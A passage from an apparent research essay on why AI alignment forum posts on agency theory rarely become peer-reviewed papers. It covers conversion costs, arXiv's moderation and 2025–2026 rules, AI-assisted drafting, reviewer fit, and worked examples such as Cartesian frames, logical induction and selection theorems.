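A funder could cover that loss without threatening anyone's salary by paying researchers to turn their forum results into papers. At Wentworth's income of $90,000 a year, or about $360 per working day, 15 days of work would cost $5,400 and the full 30 days of writing and review would cost $10,800. The Long-Term Future Fund was already paying about this much for biosecurity papers, since Pannu's grant came to $9,000 per paper and Smith's to $8,324. If the money depended on submitting a paper rather than getting it accepted, researchers would also have less reason to switch to a safer topic. Krueger was also told that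 the researchers did not know how to write machine learning papers, and the money would help less with that.

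## The work of turning a post into a paper

Estimates of how long it takes to turn a forum post into a preprint range from under an hour to about 150 hours. The low figure comes from a researcher who urged forum authors to use arXiv, and it applies to a post that already looks like a research article, which the author only has to save as a PDF and upload. The high figure comes from two people who extended and rewrote a post, and one of them logged the time.

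Neither figure includes peer review. A conference or journal has its own rules on length and format, and its reviewers usually ask for changes.

### What has to change

Some of the work of conversion improves the result, and some only makes it look like a paper.

| Part | What the author does | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | States the claim exactly, fills in skipped steps, answers objections | Substance |
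| Proofs | Writes out every step, often in an appendix | Substance, because errors tend to surface here |
| Related work | Looks for earlier results and compares them with the new one | Substance |
| Citations | Finds support for each claim, then formats the references | Some of each |
| Figures | Decides what to draw, then redraws it neatly | Some of each |
| Typesetting | Moves the text into LaTeX, the standard system for mathematical papers | Form |
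| Submission | Picks a subject category, finds an endorser if necessary, uploads | Form |

The amount of work left depends on the post. Kosoy had already put the proofs for infra-Bayesian physicalism online, so a paper would mostly need the parts other than the proofs. Wentworth's post on selection theorems contained few new proofs to write out, but a paper would have needed a much fuller argument.

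Researchers who skip the review of related work risk missing earlier results. David Manheim, the policy researcher who had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, put a paper on "dynamic safety envelopes" on arXiv without realising that Paul Christiano and others had already gone further. Manheim later called it poorly researched and said it should not have gone up. The paper had never been on the forum, where a reader might have pointed out the earlier work.

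### Rice and Manheim's 150 hours

The best-documented conversion began with Issa Rice's forum post on the reasons people give for working on agent foundations. Manheim pushed for a version on arXiv.

Rice guessed that writing the post had taken less than 20 hours. Rice then logged another 89 hours turning it into a paper, and Manheim estimated spending 20 to 60 more. The conversion therefore took between 109 and 149 hours, at least five times as long as writing the post.

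That ratio exaggerates the work of conversion, because Rice counted only the time spent writing the post and had done most of the reading and thinking while working on a larger project about AI risk. Still, the total surprised even Manheim, who had first guessed about 100 hours.

Manheim thought much of the time had been well spent. A lot of it went on writing more, making figures and adding citations, which improved the paper. Changing to a more scholarly style and struggling with margins and TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in LaTeX, did not improve it. Manheim did not say how much time went on each kind of work, so it is unclear how much a good typesetter would have saved.

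These hours can replace the invented writing time in the rule for when to submit. The earlier example assumed 25 days of writing and 5 days for a round of review. With 14 to 19 days of writing instead, the grant-funded researcher would need a chance of acceptance of roughly 34% to 47%, down from 62.5% but still well above NeurIPS's acceptance rate of about 25%. At Wentworth's income of about $45 an hour, the conversion would have cost between $4,900 and $6,700. This paper consisted of arguments, with no long proofs to write out, and there do not seem to be any logged hours for theorems.

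### What the hours bought

Manheim could compare this work with an earlier case of turning a post into a paper. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people aim at it. For example, a school that wants better exam results may stop teaching anything that is not on the exam. Garrabrant wrote a short forum post classifying the ways this can happen. Manheim disagreed with parts of it and pushed for a joint paper.

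The comments and discussion around the post took perhaps 50 hours. Manheim estimated that turning it into a paper took about another 100 hours, shared between the two authors and the people who helped edit and proofread. That time included extending the classification to cover the points of disagreement, as well as LaTeX, diagrams and polishing. In this case the conversion changed the content, because the paper had to satisfy two people who had started with different views.

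Other authors cited the paper 7 times in its first year and 50 more times after that, by Manheim's count. Google had not yet found any citations of the paper with Rice, which had come out the year before. It is fairer to compare first-year citations, of which the first paper had 7 and the second had none, for about the same amount of work. Manheim thought the exposure was very worthwhile for the first paper, and still valued the second as a more authoritative reference for its arguments than had existed before.

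Some of those 57 citations might have gone to Garrabrant's post if there had been no paper, because academics can cite forum posts too. Kosoy and Pathak, for example, cite an Alignment Forum post from July 2026. But an author who never reads the forum would not have known the post existed.

Of the projects Manheim converted into papers, the largest was the cheapest to convert. That project, on AI risk, had taken at least 1,000 hours, and probably closer to 3,000, including the work on a series of forum posts. Turning the posts into a summary report for arXiv took a couple of thousand dollars of editing, or a few dozen hours. The editors did not use LaTeX, and the diagrams were screenshots.

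So the effort of turning a post into a paper does not grow in proportion to the size of the work. It was a few per cent of the total effort for that project, but several times the effort of writing for Rice's post. This may be part of why the big frameworks mostly reached the preprint stage. An author with a modest theorem has to put similar effort into related work, figures and formatting, and has less to show for it.

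One forum reader suggested that a post should probably stay off arXiv if it took less than roughly 300 hours of work. Rice's post would have fallen far short of that, and so would Garrabrant's, unless the count included the years of thinking behind it. The paper based on Garrabrant's post was later cited 57 times.

### Getting past arXiv's moderators

Typesetting is the easiest part to hand off. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, hired someone to convert a forum post to LaTeX for about $200, which is what Wentworth earns in four to five hours. A LessWrong developer nearly finished a feature that would export any post as an academic-looking PDF, then shelved it. Some users said they would rather have an editable LaTeX file, because they would want to change the wording for an academic paper anyway.

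arXiv twice rejected Nanda's post about grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule behind them. In 2022, Nanda uploaded a PDF printed from the web page, and the moderators refused it as a "blog post", a type of content that arXiv does not accept. Other researchers blamed the layout, and one reported that Tom Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, seemed to have liked the analysis itself. But the moderators also rejected a LaTeX version, and Nanda gave up for the time being. A later version, with four co-authors, appeared at ICLR in 2023.

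Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on brain-like AI, had a similar experience with an introductory series of posts. Byrnes hired someone to write the conversion scripts, and arXiv rejected the result without saying why. Byrnes was reluctant to speculate but said the reason might have been the single-column layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, or a subject that crossed several disciplines without much mathematics. The series went on OSF, another public repository, instead.

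arXiv's written standards make the first two guesses plausible. Submissions must have properly prepared sections, figures and references, and a professional, fairly neutral tone. This puts Manheim's complaint about scholarly style in a different light. The change of style did little for the argument, but a paper that still read like a blog post might not have gone up at all. On the other hand, arXiv did take the report with the screenshots, so its moderators evidently do not insist on LaTeX.

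David Holmes, a mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv, said he had never had a problem or delay with moderation, though he called it a little opaque. He said submitting a paper usually took him less than 15 minutes.

These accounts are compatible because arXiv treats established authors and newcomers differently. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, said in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that the system relies on trust. Moderators generally let through work by people whose earlier papers caused no trouble, and they are more careful with newcomers. For most submissions, a quick look at the title and abstract is enough, and moderators often know the authors. Holmes's figure of 15 minutes applies to someone with a long record of ordinary papers in a field that arXiv knows well. A first-time author with an unusual essay would probably have an experience closer to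 Byrnes's.

A failed attempt can also make later ones harder. arXiv warns authors whose work it has declined to expect closer scrutiny of their next submissions. Before considering an appeal, it may ask for acceptance by a conventional journal, so an author who wanted only a preprint may first have to pass peer review.

Moderation still explains little about the best-known frameworks. Neither Nanda's post nor Byrnes's series was agency theory, and all four forum frameworks that became preprints got onto arXiv. Most of those four lack a peer-reviewed version, but arXiv's moderators can't block peer review. Moderation could have kept some lesser-known results off arXiv, or discouraged their authors from trying, but no list of such cases exists.

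### Stricter rules since 2025

arXiv has since become harder to use for exactly the kind of author this affects. The computer science section's ban on unreviewed position papers, which *Attention Authors* (2025) announced on 31 October 2025, also covers review articles. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their own discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. arXiv's stated reason was that language models had made papers quick and easy to write, especially papers without new research results.

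Rice and Manheim's paper is in the computer science section, under "Computers and Society", and it sets out other people's arguments. A moderator today might well class it as a review or position paper and ask for proof of peer review. A survey of selection theorems, which was probably the most natural paper to make out of Wentworth's post, might well be treated the same way. A preprint used to be an easy step between a post and a journal article, but for work like this it may now have to wait until after peer review. The rule should not apply to a paper whose main content is new theorems.

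The endorsement rule of January 2026 applies more widely but will usually take less work to satisfy. A university email address is no longer enough for a first submission, though Jones (2026) notes that people who have already posted in the same section of arXiv are exempt. Most of the well-known frameworks come from people who qualify for this exemption. Library Learning Space recorded that Ralph Wijers, then chair of arXiv's editorial council, told a reporter the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish.

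An arXiv endorser needs to know the author or see the paper, and to judge that it suits the subject area, but doesn't have to check the proofs. Most scientists who have been active on arXiv for a few years can endorse. A theorist whose grant application included references from MIRI or Oxford could probably get an endorsement with one email. Someone who has only talked to other people on the forum may have to write to strangers, and arXiv asks authors not to send such requests in bulk.

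### How Cartesian frames was rewritten for philosophers

The most important work in turning Cartesian frames into a paper was adapting the framework for a different audience, which hired help could not have done. Garrabrant had developed it on the Alignment Forum. The paper, which he wrote with the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, is aimed at people who study decisions.

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of possible environment states, and · is a function that takes an option a and a state e and gives the resulting world, a · e.

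The paper's example is a driver choosing between a seaside road and a highway. The worlds are just numbers for how much the driver likes each outcome:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Here A contains the two roads, E contains the three kinds of weather, and seaside · sun = 7. The highway is always fast, while the seaside road is slow in the rain and has a view only in the sun.

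This is an ordinary decision table, but the framework also provides ways to relate one table to another. Suppose the driver discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather, which adds a third row. The driver with two roads is then an "additive subagent" of the driver with three, with the same environment but fewer options. A driver who knows all three roads but promises never to take the country road is in the same position as the driver with two, so the framework can also describe commitments.

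A "multiplicative subagent" is more like one member of a team. A company's sales department makes some of the company's choices and treats the finance department's actions as part of its environment, along with the market and the weather. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that whenever one agent is part of another, the relationship breaks down into these two steps. The larger agent first gives up some of its options, then hands over part of the remaining choice to the environment.

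The relations between tables rest on a precise kind of map, called a morphism. A morphism from a frame (A, E, ·) to a frame (B, F, ⋆) consists of two functions pointing in opposite directions: g turns options in A into options in B, and h turns states in F back into states in E. They must satisfy

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every option a in A and every state f in F. In words, translating the option and translating the state have to lead to the same world. There is a morphism from the two-road table to the three-road table that sends each road and each kind of weather to itself. There is none in the other direction, because the country road always gives 6 and no entry in the smaller table is a 6.

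Mathematicians already knew these objects as Chu spaces, which they usually study with category theory, an abstract theory of structures and the maps between them. The paper uses tables in the main text where possible and puts much of the category theory in an appendix.

It also opens with philosophers' problems. It first argues that decision theorists have mostly asked how to evaluate acts and have said less about the acts themselves. It then takes up a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage. People make decisions using a simplified picture of the world, so what guarantees that the best act in that picture is also best in a more detailed one?

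The framework makes moving between the two pictures a definite operation, though it does not solve Savage's puzzle. In another of the paper's examples, an agent can ask for chocolate or not, and the four possible environments offer apples or oranges, with or without chocolate. If the agent scores either fruit at 2 and chocolate at 3, replacing each snack with its score makes each apple column identical to the matching orange column. Deleting the duplicates leaves two columns, for fruit alone and fruit with chocolate. Asking for chocolate scores 2 in the first and 3 in the second, while not asking scores 2 in both. The smaller table no longer shows which fruit the agent gets, but it keeps everything that matters for the choice.

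The introduction then covers whether rational individuals can form an irrational group and how the framework differs from Arrow's theorem on combining people's preferences. The authors mention AI only briefly, noting that a company's worries about whether its departments share its aims resemble questions about AI alignment.

Of the parts listed in the earlier table, the new co-authors changed the argument and the related work but not the core definition. Garrabrant would probably have needed more than the 100 hours that went into the Goodhart paper to learn the literature on Savage and on group rationality on his own. Turning a post into a paper takes much less work with co-authors who already know the literature, and those with academic careers also have more to gain from a publication, but an independent theorist has to find them first.

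### Why a finished preprint might stop there

*Cartesian Frames* lists no journal, and five years later it still has no known journal version. There is no public record of whether the authors submitted it anywhere.

If theorists with finished preprints did not submit them to journals, the work of turning a post into a paper is a poor explanation. In the invented example, they have already spent the 25 days of writing. The expected return from submitting is still 15 days, three times the 5 days that a round of review takes, so by that rule almost anyone with a finished preprint should submit it.

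The remaining work may take more than 5 days. Most of the paper is definitions, and the authors say they expect its usefulness to philosophy to become clear to readers. A referee might well have asked for a worked-out application to an existing problem, which could take months. A journal article may also have mattered very little to the authors, or they may have submitted the paper and had it rejected. The work of conversion is a more convincing reason for the eleven months between Garrabrant's first post and the preprint than for the five years since.

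### What AI drafting has changed

Language models can now do much of this work. Kosoy and Pathak's preprint of October 2026 describes in unusual detail what they used AI for. Over several months of research, they held many brainstorming sessions, first with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and then with GPT 6. They proved most of the results themselves, but GPT 6 Astra improved the main bound after they gave it their notes.

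The authors largely wrote the main body themselves, but they also used GPT 6 and two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, for the writing. The models followed detailed writing guidelines to draft the appendix proofs from notes that already contained them. The authors then revised both the guidelines and the drafts over several rounds.

AI did much of the work of writing out full proofs, which could be the longest part of converting a theorem-heavy forum sequence. The authors did most of the explaining themselves, and the drafting still needed a lot of supervision. They do not say how many hours they saved, and their paper presented new research rather than converting a forum sequence. An old sequence with complete proofs might be easier to convert, because the notes the models need are already online.

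There is little sign that faster drafting has turned many old forum posts into papers, at least among the well-known frameworks. Selection theorems, for example, still have no known preprint. This suggests that writing time was not the main obstacle, but it is still early, since the models that Kosoy and Pathak used are all recent.

Papers have become easier to write, so arXiv also has far more of them to check. Boboris (2026) reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, with almost 9,000 support tickets arising from the latter. The artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in those two years, according to The Insider (2026). Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each author to two submissions a month. Rejected papers count towards the limit, and a joint paper counts only against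 the person who uploads it.

Few theorists write more than two papers a month, so the limit will rarely affect them individually. It would hinder one forum reader's suggestion that other people choose, format and submit the best posts so that the authors would not have to do anything. One volunteer could now upload at most 24 papers a year.

Careless use of AI carries a larger penalty. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that an author who submits unchecked language model output to arXiv risks a year's suspension. Afterward, arXiv may accept only work that has already passed peer review, typically until the author has submitted three such papers. arXiv looks for evidence such as references to papers that do not exist. Leaving related work and citations to a model is therefore dangerous, especially for an author who turned to AI because the academic literature was unfamiliar.

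## Whether suitable reviewers and readers existed

Reviewers will recommend a paper only if they can follow it and think its question matters. Agency theory borrows from logic, economics, philosophy and machine learning, and few people know all four well. An editor may therefore send a paper to a reviewer who understands only part of it and doubts that the rest is worthwhile. This lowers p, the chance of acceptance in the rule for when to submit, and an author who expects such a reviewer may not submit.

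This explanation works only if journals were less likely to accept agency theory than other work of similar quality. A low chance of acceptance is not enough, because academics also face low chances and submit anyway.

### Three kinds of poor fit

Reviewers can be a poor fit for a paper because its mathematics is unfamiliar and takes them too long to check, or because nobody in their field is working on its question. If a paper has no benchmark, experiment or worked application, reviewers also lack a familiar way to judge whether a correct result is important.

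Open Philanthropy received all of these complaints in 2016, when it commissioned reviews of MIRI's papers from four technical advisers and eight outside academics. Soares (2016) replied to many of the reviewers' remarks in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*.

| Poor fit | A reviewer's complaint | Soares's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar mathematics | A paper on delayed feedback rebuilt an existing framework with unclear notation | The notation was more unusual than necessary, because MIRI was new to the subfield |
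| Unfamiliar question | The general area was promising, but MIRI's particular problems were unexciting | MIRI deliberately chose questions that did not suit established methods |
| Nothing to test | A paper on probabilities for logical statements had no natural examples where it beat earlier methods | This was a real weakness |

The paper on delayed feedback belonged to online learning, the study of algorithms that make a prediction, see the outcome and adjust. MIRI wanted to treat the results of long computations as outcomes that might take arbitrarily long to arrive. Specialists saw this as a needlessly general version of a problem they already knew. Before the reviews arrived, Soares had given the paper an 8% chance of a "good" verdict from outsiders and admitted that it squeezed a problem into a field where it didn't really fit.

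MIRI had met this reaction before. Soares expected the comments on a companion paper to resemble earlier ones from IJCAI, a large AI conference. The IJCAI reviewers had found the mathematics correct but could not tell whether it was hard, what problem it solved or where anyone would apply it. So at least some of this early work was submitted to a conference, though a list of publications would not show it.

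Besides poor fit, another problem was that one outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of the delayed-feedback paper's main theorem, although Soares had expected no serious errors. The reviewer thought the proof could probably be repaired, and Jessica Taylor wrote up the missing steps.

Open Philanthropy also struggled to find reviewers. So few people had the right background that it got only one outside review of *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about how theorem-proving software can reason about its own proofs. But that reviewer was impressed, and the paper had already appeared in 2015 at a specialist conference on theorem proving, where suitable reviewers can be easy to find even if they are rare elsewhere.

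A critic of MIRI offered a simpler explanation in *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, an online exchange from 2016, which was that the research was probably just not very good. An Open Philanthropy officer who had worked with MIRI had spent about 100 hours trying to understand its agenda, and the funder was still unconvinced. The critic bet $1,000 at even odds that the next assessment would be no more favourable, and lost. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) described the enthusiastic review of logical induction and added that nobody of similar standing had been so excited about MIRI's technical work before, but the funder remained sceptical of the research as a whole. One strong review doesn't make the weaker papers any better, and their quality probably explains some of their reception.

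### Seven philosophy journals

Stuart Armstrong, who later became one of the Alignment Forum's most prolific theorists, tried to publish in philosophy. His preprint (Armstrong, 2011) introduced anthropic decision theory, a theory of how to act when there may be several copies of you and you cannot tell which one you are.

The usual example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. Each time she wakes, she can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she buys each time at a price of £x, she loses £x once if it was heads and gains £(1 − x) twice if it was tails.

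If Beauty cares about her total winnings, she should buy as long as

½ · (−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) ≥ 0

which means paying up to about 67p. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, the factor of 2 disappears and she should pay only up to 50p. Philosophers have mostly argued about how likely Beauty should think tails is when she wakes, and their main answers are 2/3 and 1/2. On Armstrong's approach, she can bet sensibly without answering that question, as long as she knows what she cares about.

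Armstrong described what happened to the paper in the comments on *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*. The paper went to seven journals in turn: *Philosophical Quarterly*, *Philosophical Review*, *Mind*, *Synthese*, *Erkenntnis*, *The Journal of Philosophy* and the *Harvard Review of Philosophy*. Some asked for changes, which Armstrong made, but all seven eventually rejected it, occasionally by a narrow margin. Reviewers thought the paper was not important enough, or were committed to the question about probability. Some also complained about the explanations but disagreed about what was wrong with them.

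Armstrong concluded that the paper did not belong to any of philosophy's "silos". It answered a question specialists were not asking and claimed that theirs was meaningless, without citing the literature that might have supported this. Even arXiv had no obvious category for it. The preprint is filed under the physics category for data analysis and statistics, and cross-listed under artificial intelligence, high-energy physics and popular physics.

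Seven rejections are weaker evidence of poor fit than they may seem. Highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, according to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A paper with a 5% chance at each journal would be rejected by all seven about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). A much stronger paper, with a 20% chance at each, would still be rejected by all seven about 21% of the time. The reasons for the rejections are better evidence than their number, although only Armstrong's summary of them is public.

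Armstrong was also not an independent researcher, and gave an Oxford philosophy address on a technical report version of the paper. The case supports the idea that papers on unfamiliar questions are hard to publish, but people in universities evidently have this difficulty too.

### Wei Dai's cryptography paper

In the same comments, Wei Dai told a story sometimes cited alongside Armstrong's. Dai had proposed an early form of digital money and later started the line of decision theory that Armstrong's paper drew on. As an intern at an industrial research lab, Dai found a fairly simple improvement to a widely used cryptographic tool, then spent a month or two writing it up with a mentor who had been a professor.

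A leading cryptography conference rejected the paper. Dai thought none of the reviewers had understood the main idea, and their comments were too short to show how to improve the paper. The mentor was not surprised and suggested discussing where to send it next. Dai decided to have nothing more to do with academic publishing.

This rejection is poor evidence about agency theory, because the paper was about cryptography and went to a cryptography conference. A former professor had also helped with the academic conventions. If Dai was right about the reviewers, a paper can get useless comments even when its subject fits the conference.

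The mentor's reaction may be more informative. In the earlier invented example, even the doctoral student needs a 12.5% chance of acceptance to justify submitting once, which is well above the acceptance rate at a top philosophy journal. Academics accept the lower odds because they expect to try several venues. A theorist who treats the first rejection as a final judgment on the work will publish much less than an equally good one who treats it as routine.

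### A referee explains a rejection

Referees' reports usually stay private, but Schwarz published most of one. It concerned *Functional Decision Theory*, a paper by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI.

One case behind functional decision theory is a prisoner's dilemma. Twinky and her clone are under arrest. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison, and if both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other gets ten. Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among philosophers, Twinky compares the effects of each choice. She gets less time by confessing whatever her clone does, so both confess and serve five years. Under functional decision theory, she considers what would happen if the decision procedure she shares with her clone recommended silence. Both would then stay silent and serve one year.

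A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so if it recommends silence, supposing that it recommends confessing is like supposing that 7 is even. In ordinary mathematics, any statement follows from a false one. The theory therefore needs a special account of what such suppositions imply, which Soares and Yudkowsky listed as an open question.

Schwarz thought some of the theory's recommendations were "insane", but did not count this against the paper. Schwarz expected a philosophy paper to make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the literature and have coherent arguments, and thought this one did only the first. For example, it switched between definitions of its own theory and did not mention similar proposals by the philosophers Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. Schwarz recommended major revisions, but the authors had already revised the paper once, and the editors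 rejected it.

Schwarz denied that the journal had rejected the paper because its authors were outsiders. The editors had found a referee who worked on decision theory, understood the proposal and considered its point significant. The remaining problems were mostly in the writing and scholarship, and more work could have fixed them. Training still matters here, because a philosopher could more easily have guessed which earlier theories a referee would expect to see.

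Soares and Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher, later defended the theory in "Cheating Death in Damascus", which appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the seven journals that had rejected Armstrong. The journal accepted the paper even though the theory lacked the profession's support. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, whose author had read a revised version of the paper, observed that many people in the rationalist community took the theory very seriously but academic decision theorists did not.

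### Logical induction at a conference

The work on logical induction had suitable reviewers within a year. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the conference version, gives the details of the trading scheme described earlier. A deductive process proves more statements over time, and the market sets new prices each day. The market is a "logical inductor" if no trader can exploit it with orders that a computer can work out efficiently (in polynomial time).

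It follows that prices must eventually settle. Suppose the price of some statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 cents and sell it at 60. Its profits would grow by 20 cents with every swing while it never had more than one share at risk, which is impossible against a logical inductor.

A similar trade explains the 10% figure for late digits of π. If the market kept pricing shares in "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents, a trader could sell one share for each of thousands of digits. It would pay out a dollar on about a tenth of them and keep an average of roughly 20 cents per share.

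Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties people might want from such a method, such as good calibration and trust in its own future beliefs. They designed theirs only so that a computer can run it and no efficient trader can exploit it, and the other ten properties follow from these two. Their main theorem is that a logical inductor exists for any deductive process.

"Logical Induction" had some of the features that ought to put reviewers off. It reported no experiment, and in the full paper Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". But the statistician I. J. Good had raised the question it addressed by 1950, and its method was related to the "Dutch book" argument, in which a bookmaker makes a sure profit from someone with inconsistent beliefs. Philosophers and economists have used such arguments for about a century.

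The conference was also a good match. TARK's *Accepted Papers* (2017) lists the paper alongside others on blockchains, the logic of knowledge and the evolution of preferences. TARK exists to bring researchers from different fields together (Verbrugge, 2023, *Proceedings of the Nineteenth conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge*). It held its sixteenth meeting in 2017, so agency theorists had somewhere suitable to send papers before the Alignment Forum opened.

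TARK accepted only the conference version of the logical induction paper, which leaves out the proofs for lack of space and refers readers to the full paper of more than 120 pages. In the 2016 exchange about publication, a MIRI representative wrote that logical induction was "being submitted to journals", but no journal version is known ten years later. Referees would hesitate over a paper of that length, even if its subject suited the journal.

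### Finite factored sets

Finite factored sets are a better example of unfamiliar mathematics. They are an alternative to Judea Pearl's well-known methods for inferring cause and effect from data, which start from a given list of variables. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) wanted to drop this list and consider every variable that anyone could define.

A finite factored set is a finite set together with a way of identifying each member by its values on separate factors. The preprint gives the set {0, 1, 2, 3} as an example. In binary, its members are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Three yes-or-no questions split them into equal halves: whether the first digit is 1, whether the second digit is 1, and whether the digits differ. The answers to any two of these identify the number, so each pair of questions is a factorisation. A fourth factorisation has one factor with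 four possible values.

A variable's "history" is the smallest set of factors that fixes its value. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper part of the other's, and two variables are "orthogonal" if their histories share no factors. Garrabrant proved that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution on the factored set, and that the same holds when some other variable is already known.

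An invented example shows how this can reveal an order in time. A sender transmits a 1 with probability 70% and a 0 otherwise, and a noisy line flips one digit in ten. The first digit below was sent and the second was received.

| Outcome | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 27% | 3% | 7% | 63% |

Someone who had only these four probabilities, and did not know what the digits meant, could still work out which digit came first. The digits differ 10% of the time whether the first is 0 (3 out of 30) or 1 (7 out of 70), so whether they differ is independent of the first digit. It does depend on the second, because they differ about 21% of the time when the second is 0 and about 5% of the time when it is 1.

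If the independence is not a coincidence, the first digit and the difference have separate histories. The second digit and the difference together determine the first digit, so the first digit's history must lie inside the second's. By the same reasoning, the difference's history also lies inside the second digit's. The second digit's history is therefore larger than the first's, so the first digit came earlier.

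Pearl's standard methods, applied to the two digits alone, would find a correlation that fits either order. Adding the difference as a third variable does not help, because the two digits determine it completely. Garrabrant notes that these methods lack tools for such cases unless someone can also intervene in the system.

The material is not very difficult, but it was new. Garrabrant was surprised to find that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a standard reference for mathematicians, had no entry for the number of ways to factorise a set, and he added one in April 2021. The preprint also stops using Pearl's framework after the introduction, so a reviewer who had spent years on causal graphs would have had to learn a separate theory before judging the results.

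Later work was closer to what such reviewers know. Garrabrant and colleagues presented factored space models as a contribution to research on causality. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) restates the theory in standard probability terms, extends it beyond finite sets, and shows how its central idea generalises Pearl's test for independence in a causal graph. No reviewed version is known for either of these preprints or for the original.

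By 2025, reviewers existed for a neighbouring question, when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a complicated one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), which addresses that question, appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* 28 months after submission. The theory had an obvious use because it can help explain what happens inside neural networks. A year later, a conference on causality accepted *Abstractions in Causal Models and Game Structures* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2026), which extends such ideas to systems of several agents. A total lack of suitable reviewers therefore cannot explain why factored space models remain a preprint, though a reviewer may still prefer an extension of familiar causal models to a replacement for them.

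### What a selection theorem claims

A selection theorem, in Wentworth's sense, draws conclusions about what a system is like from its success under selection.

In a classic result about gambling, many gamblers bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Those who stake 20% of their money on heads each time see it grow by about 2% per toss in the long run, the fastest growth possible. Those who stake half lose about 3% per toss, even though every bet is in their favour. After thousands of tosses, nearly all the money belongs to gamblers who stake close to 20%.

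An observer who knows only that a gambler finished first can therefore infer how the gambler bets, and even something like a belief. The best stake at even odds is 2q − 1, where q is the probability of heads, so a gambler who stakes 20% acts as if that probability were 60%.

Wentworth wanted more general theorems of this kind, about agents' goals and world models. Other people proved some and published them at leading conferences.

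### Theorems from Google DeepMind

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, appeared in 2024 at ICLR, one of the three largest machine learning conferences. It received an honourable mention in the outstanding paper awards. Its theorem concerns agents that still make good decisions after their surroundings change in many ways.

Suppose an agent checks a barometer to decide whether to take an umbrella. A low reading predicts rain, but tampering with the needle does not make rain more likely. To cope with such tampering, the agent has to treat the reading as a sign of rain, not a cause of it. Richens and Everitt proved that anyone who observed the agent's choices under enough such changes could reconstruct the causal relations that matter for its decision, including their probabilities.

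The reconstruction finds the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an umbrella is worth carrying only if the chance of rain is above 50%, and an intervention cancels the rain on a random share of days. If the agent leaves the umbrella at home once this share passes 37.5%, the original chance of rain, r, must satisfy 0.625 · r = 0.5. So r is 80%, and the agent has behaved as if it knew this. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the observer gets an approximate model. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the weather.

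*General Agents Need World Models*, by Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Everitt, appeared in 2025 at ICML, another of the three conferences. It covers agents whose actions do change their surroundings. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with some unknown probability. An observer asks the robot to push 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, succeeding at most k times or succeeding more than k times. A capable robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If its choice switches at around k = 30, the observer can infer that a push opens the door about 30% of the time. Longer goals give more precise estimates. An agent that only plans one step ahead need not contain a world model.

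Both results are selection theorems, though they aren't called that, because they derive a structure from good performance. They are slightly weaker than the phrase "world model" may suggest, because they show that an observer can extract a model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent stores it in some identifiable part.

The DeepMind papers differed from Wentworth's post in several ways at once:

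| | Wentworth's post | DeepMind papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mostly still to be developed | Causal diagrams and Markov decision processes, both standard |
| Question | What structures does selection produce? | Do capable agents need a model of the world? |
| Test | None | Small simulations |
| Main content | A research programme | Finished theorems with proofs |
| Authors' position | Grants | Jobs at a company that often publishes at these conferences |

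Machine learning researchers had argued for decades about whether agents need world models, so reviewers did not need persuading that the question mattered. The papers on this question are therefore the best evidence against the claim that agency theory as such could not find an audience. The power-seeking theorems at NeurIPS in 2021, which came from a doctoral student with a grant, are further evidence against it.

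The evidence better fits a narrower version of the explanation, in which results about agents could pass review when stated in mathematics that reviewers already used, but new frameworks were harder to get accepted. The DeepMind papers cannot show how much their authors' jobs helped, because no grant-funded theorist submitted the same theorems.

A theorist can also improve a poor fit by translating a new framework into a field's own terms, as Kosoy eventually did for infra-Bayesianism in learning theory. This raises p, but also c, the effort of conversion and review. Translation can damage the work too. Soares predicted that reviewers of the delayed-feedback paper would ask for the standard simplifications of online learning, and objected that most of these would disconnect the paper from the problem it was meant to help solve.

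## Forum comments as a substitute for peer review

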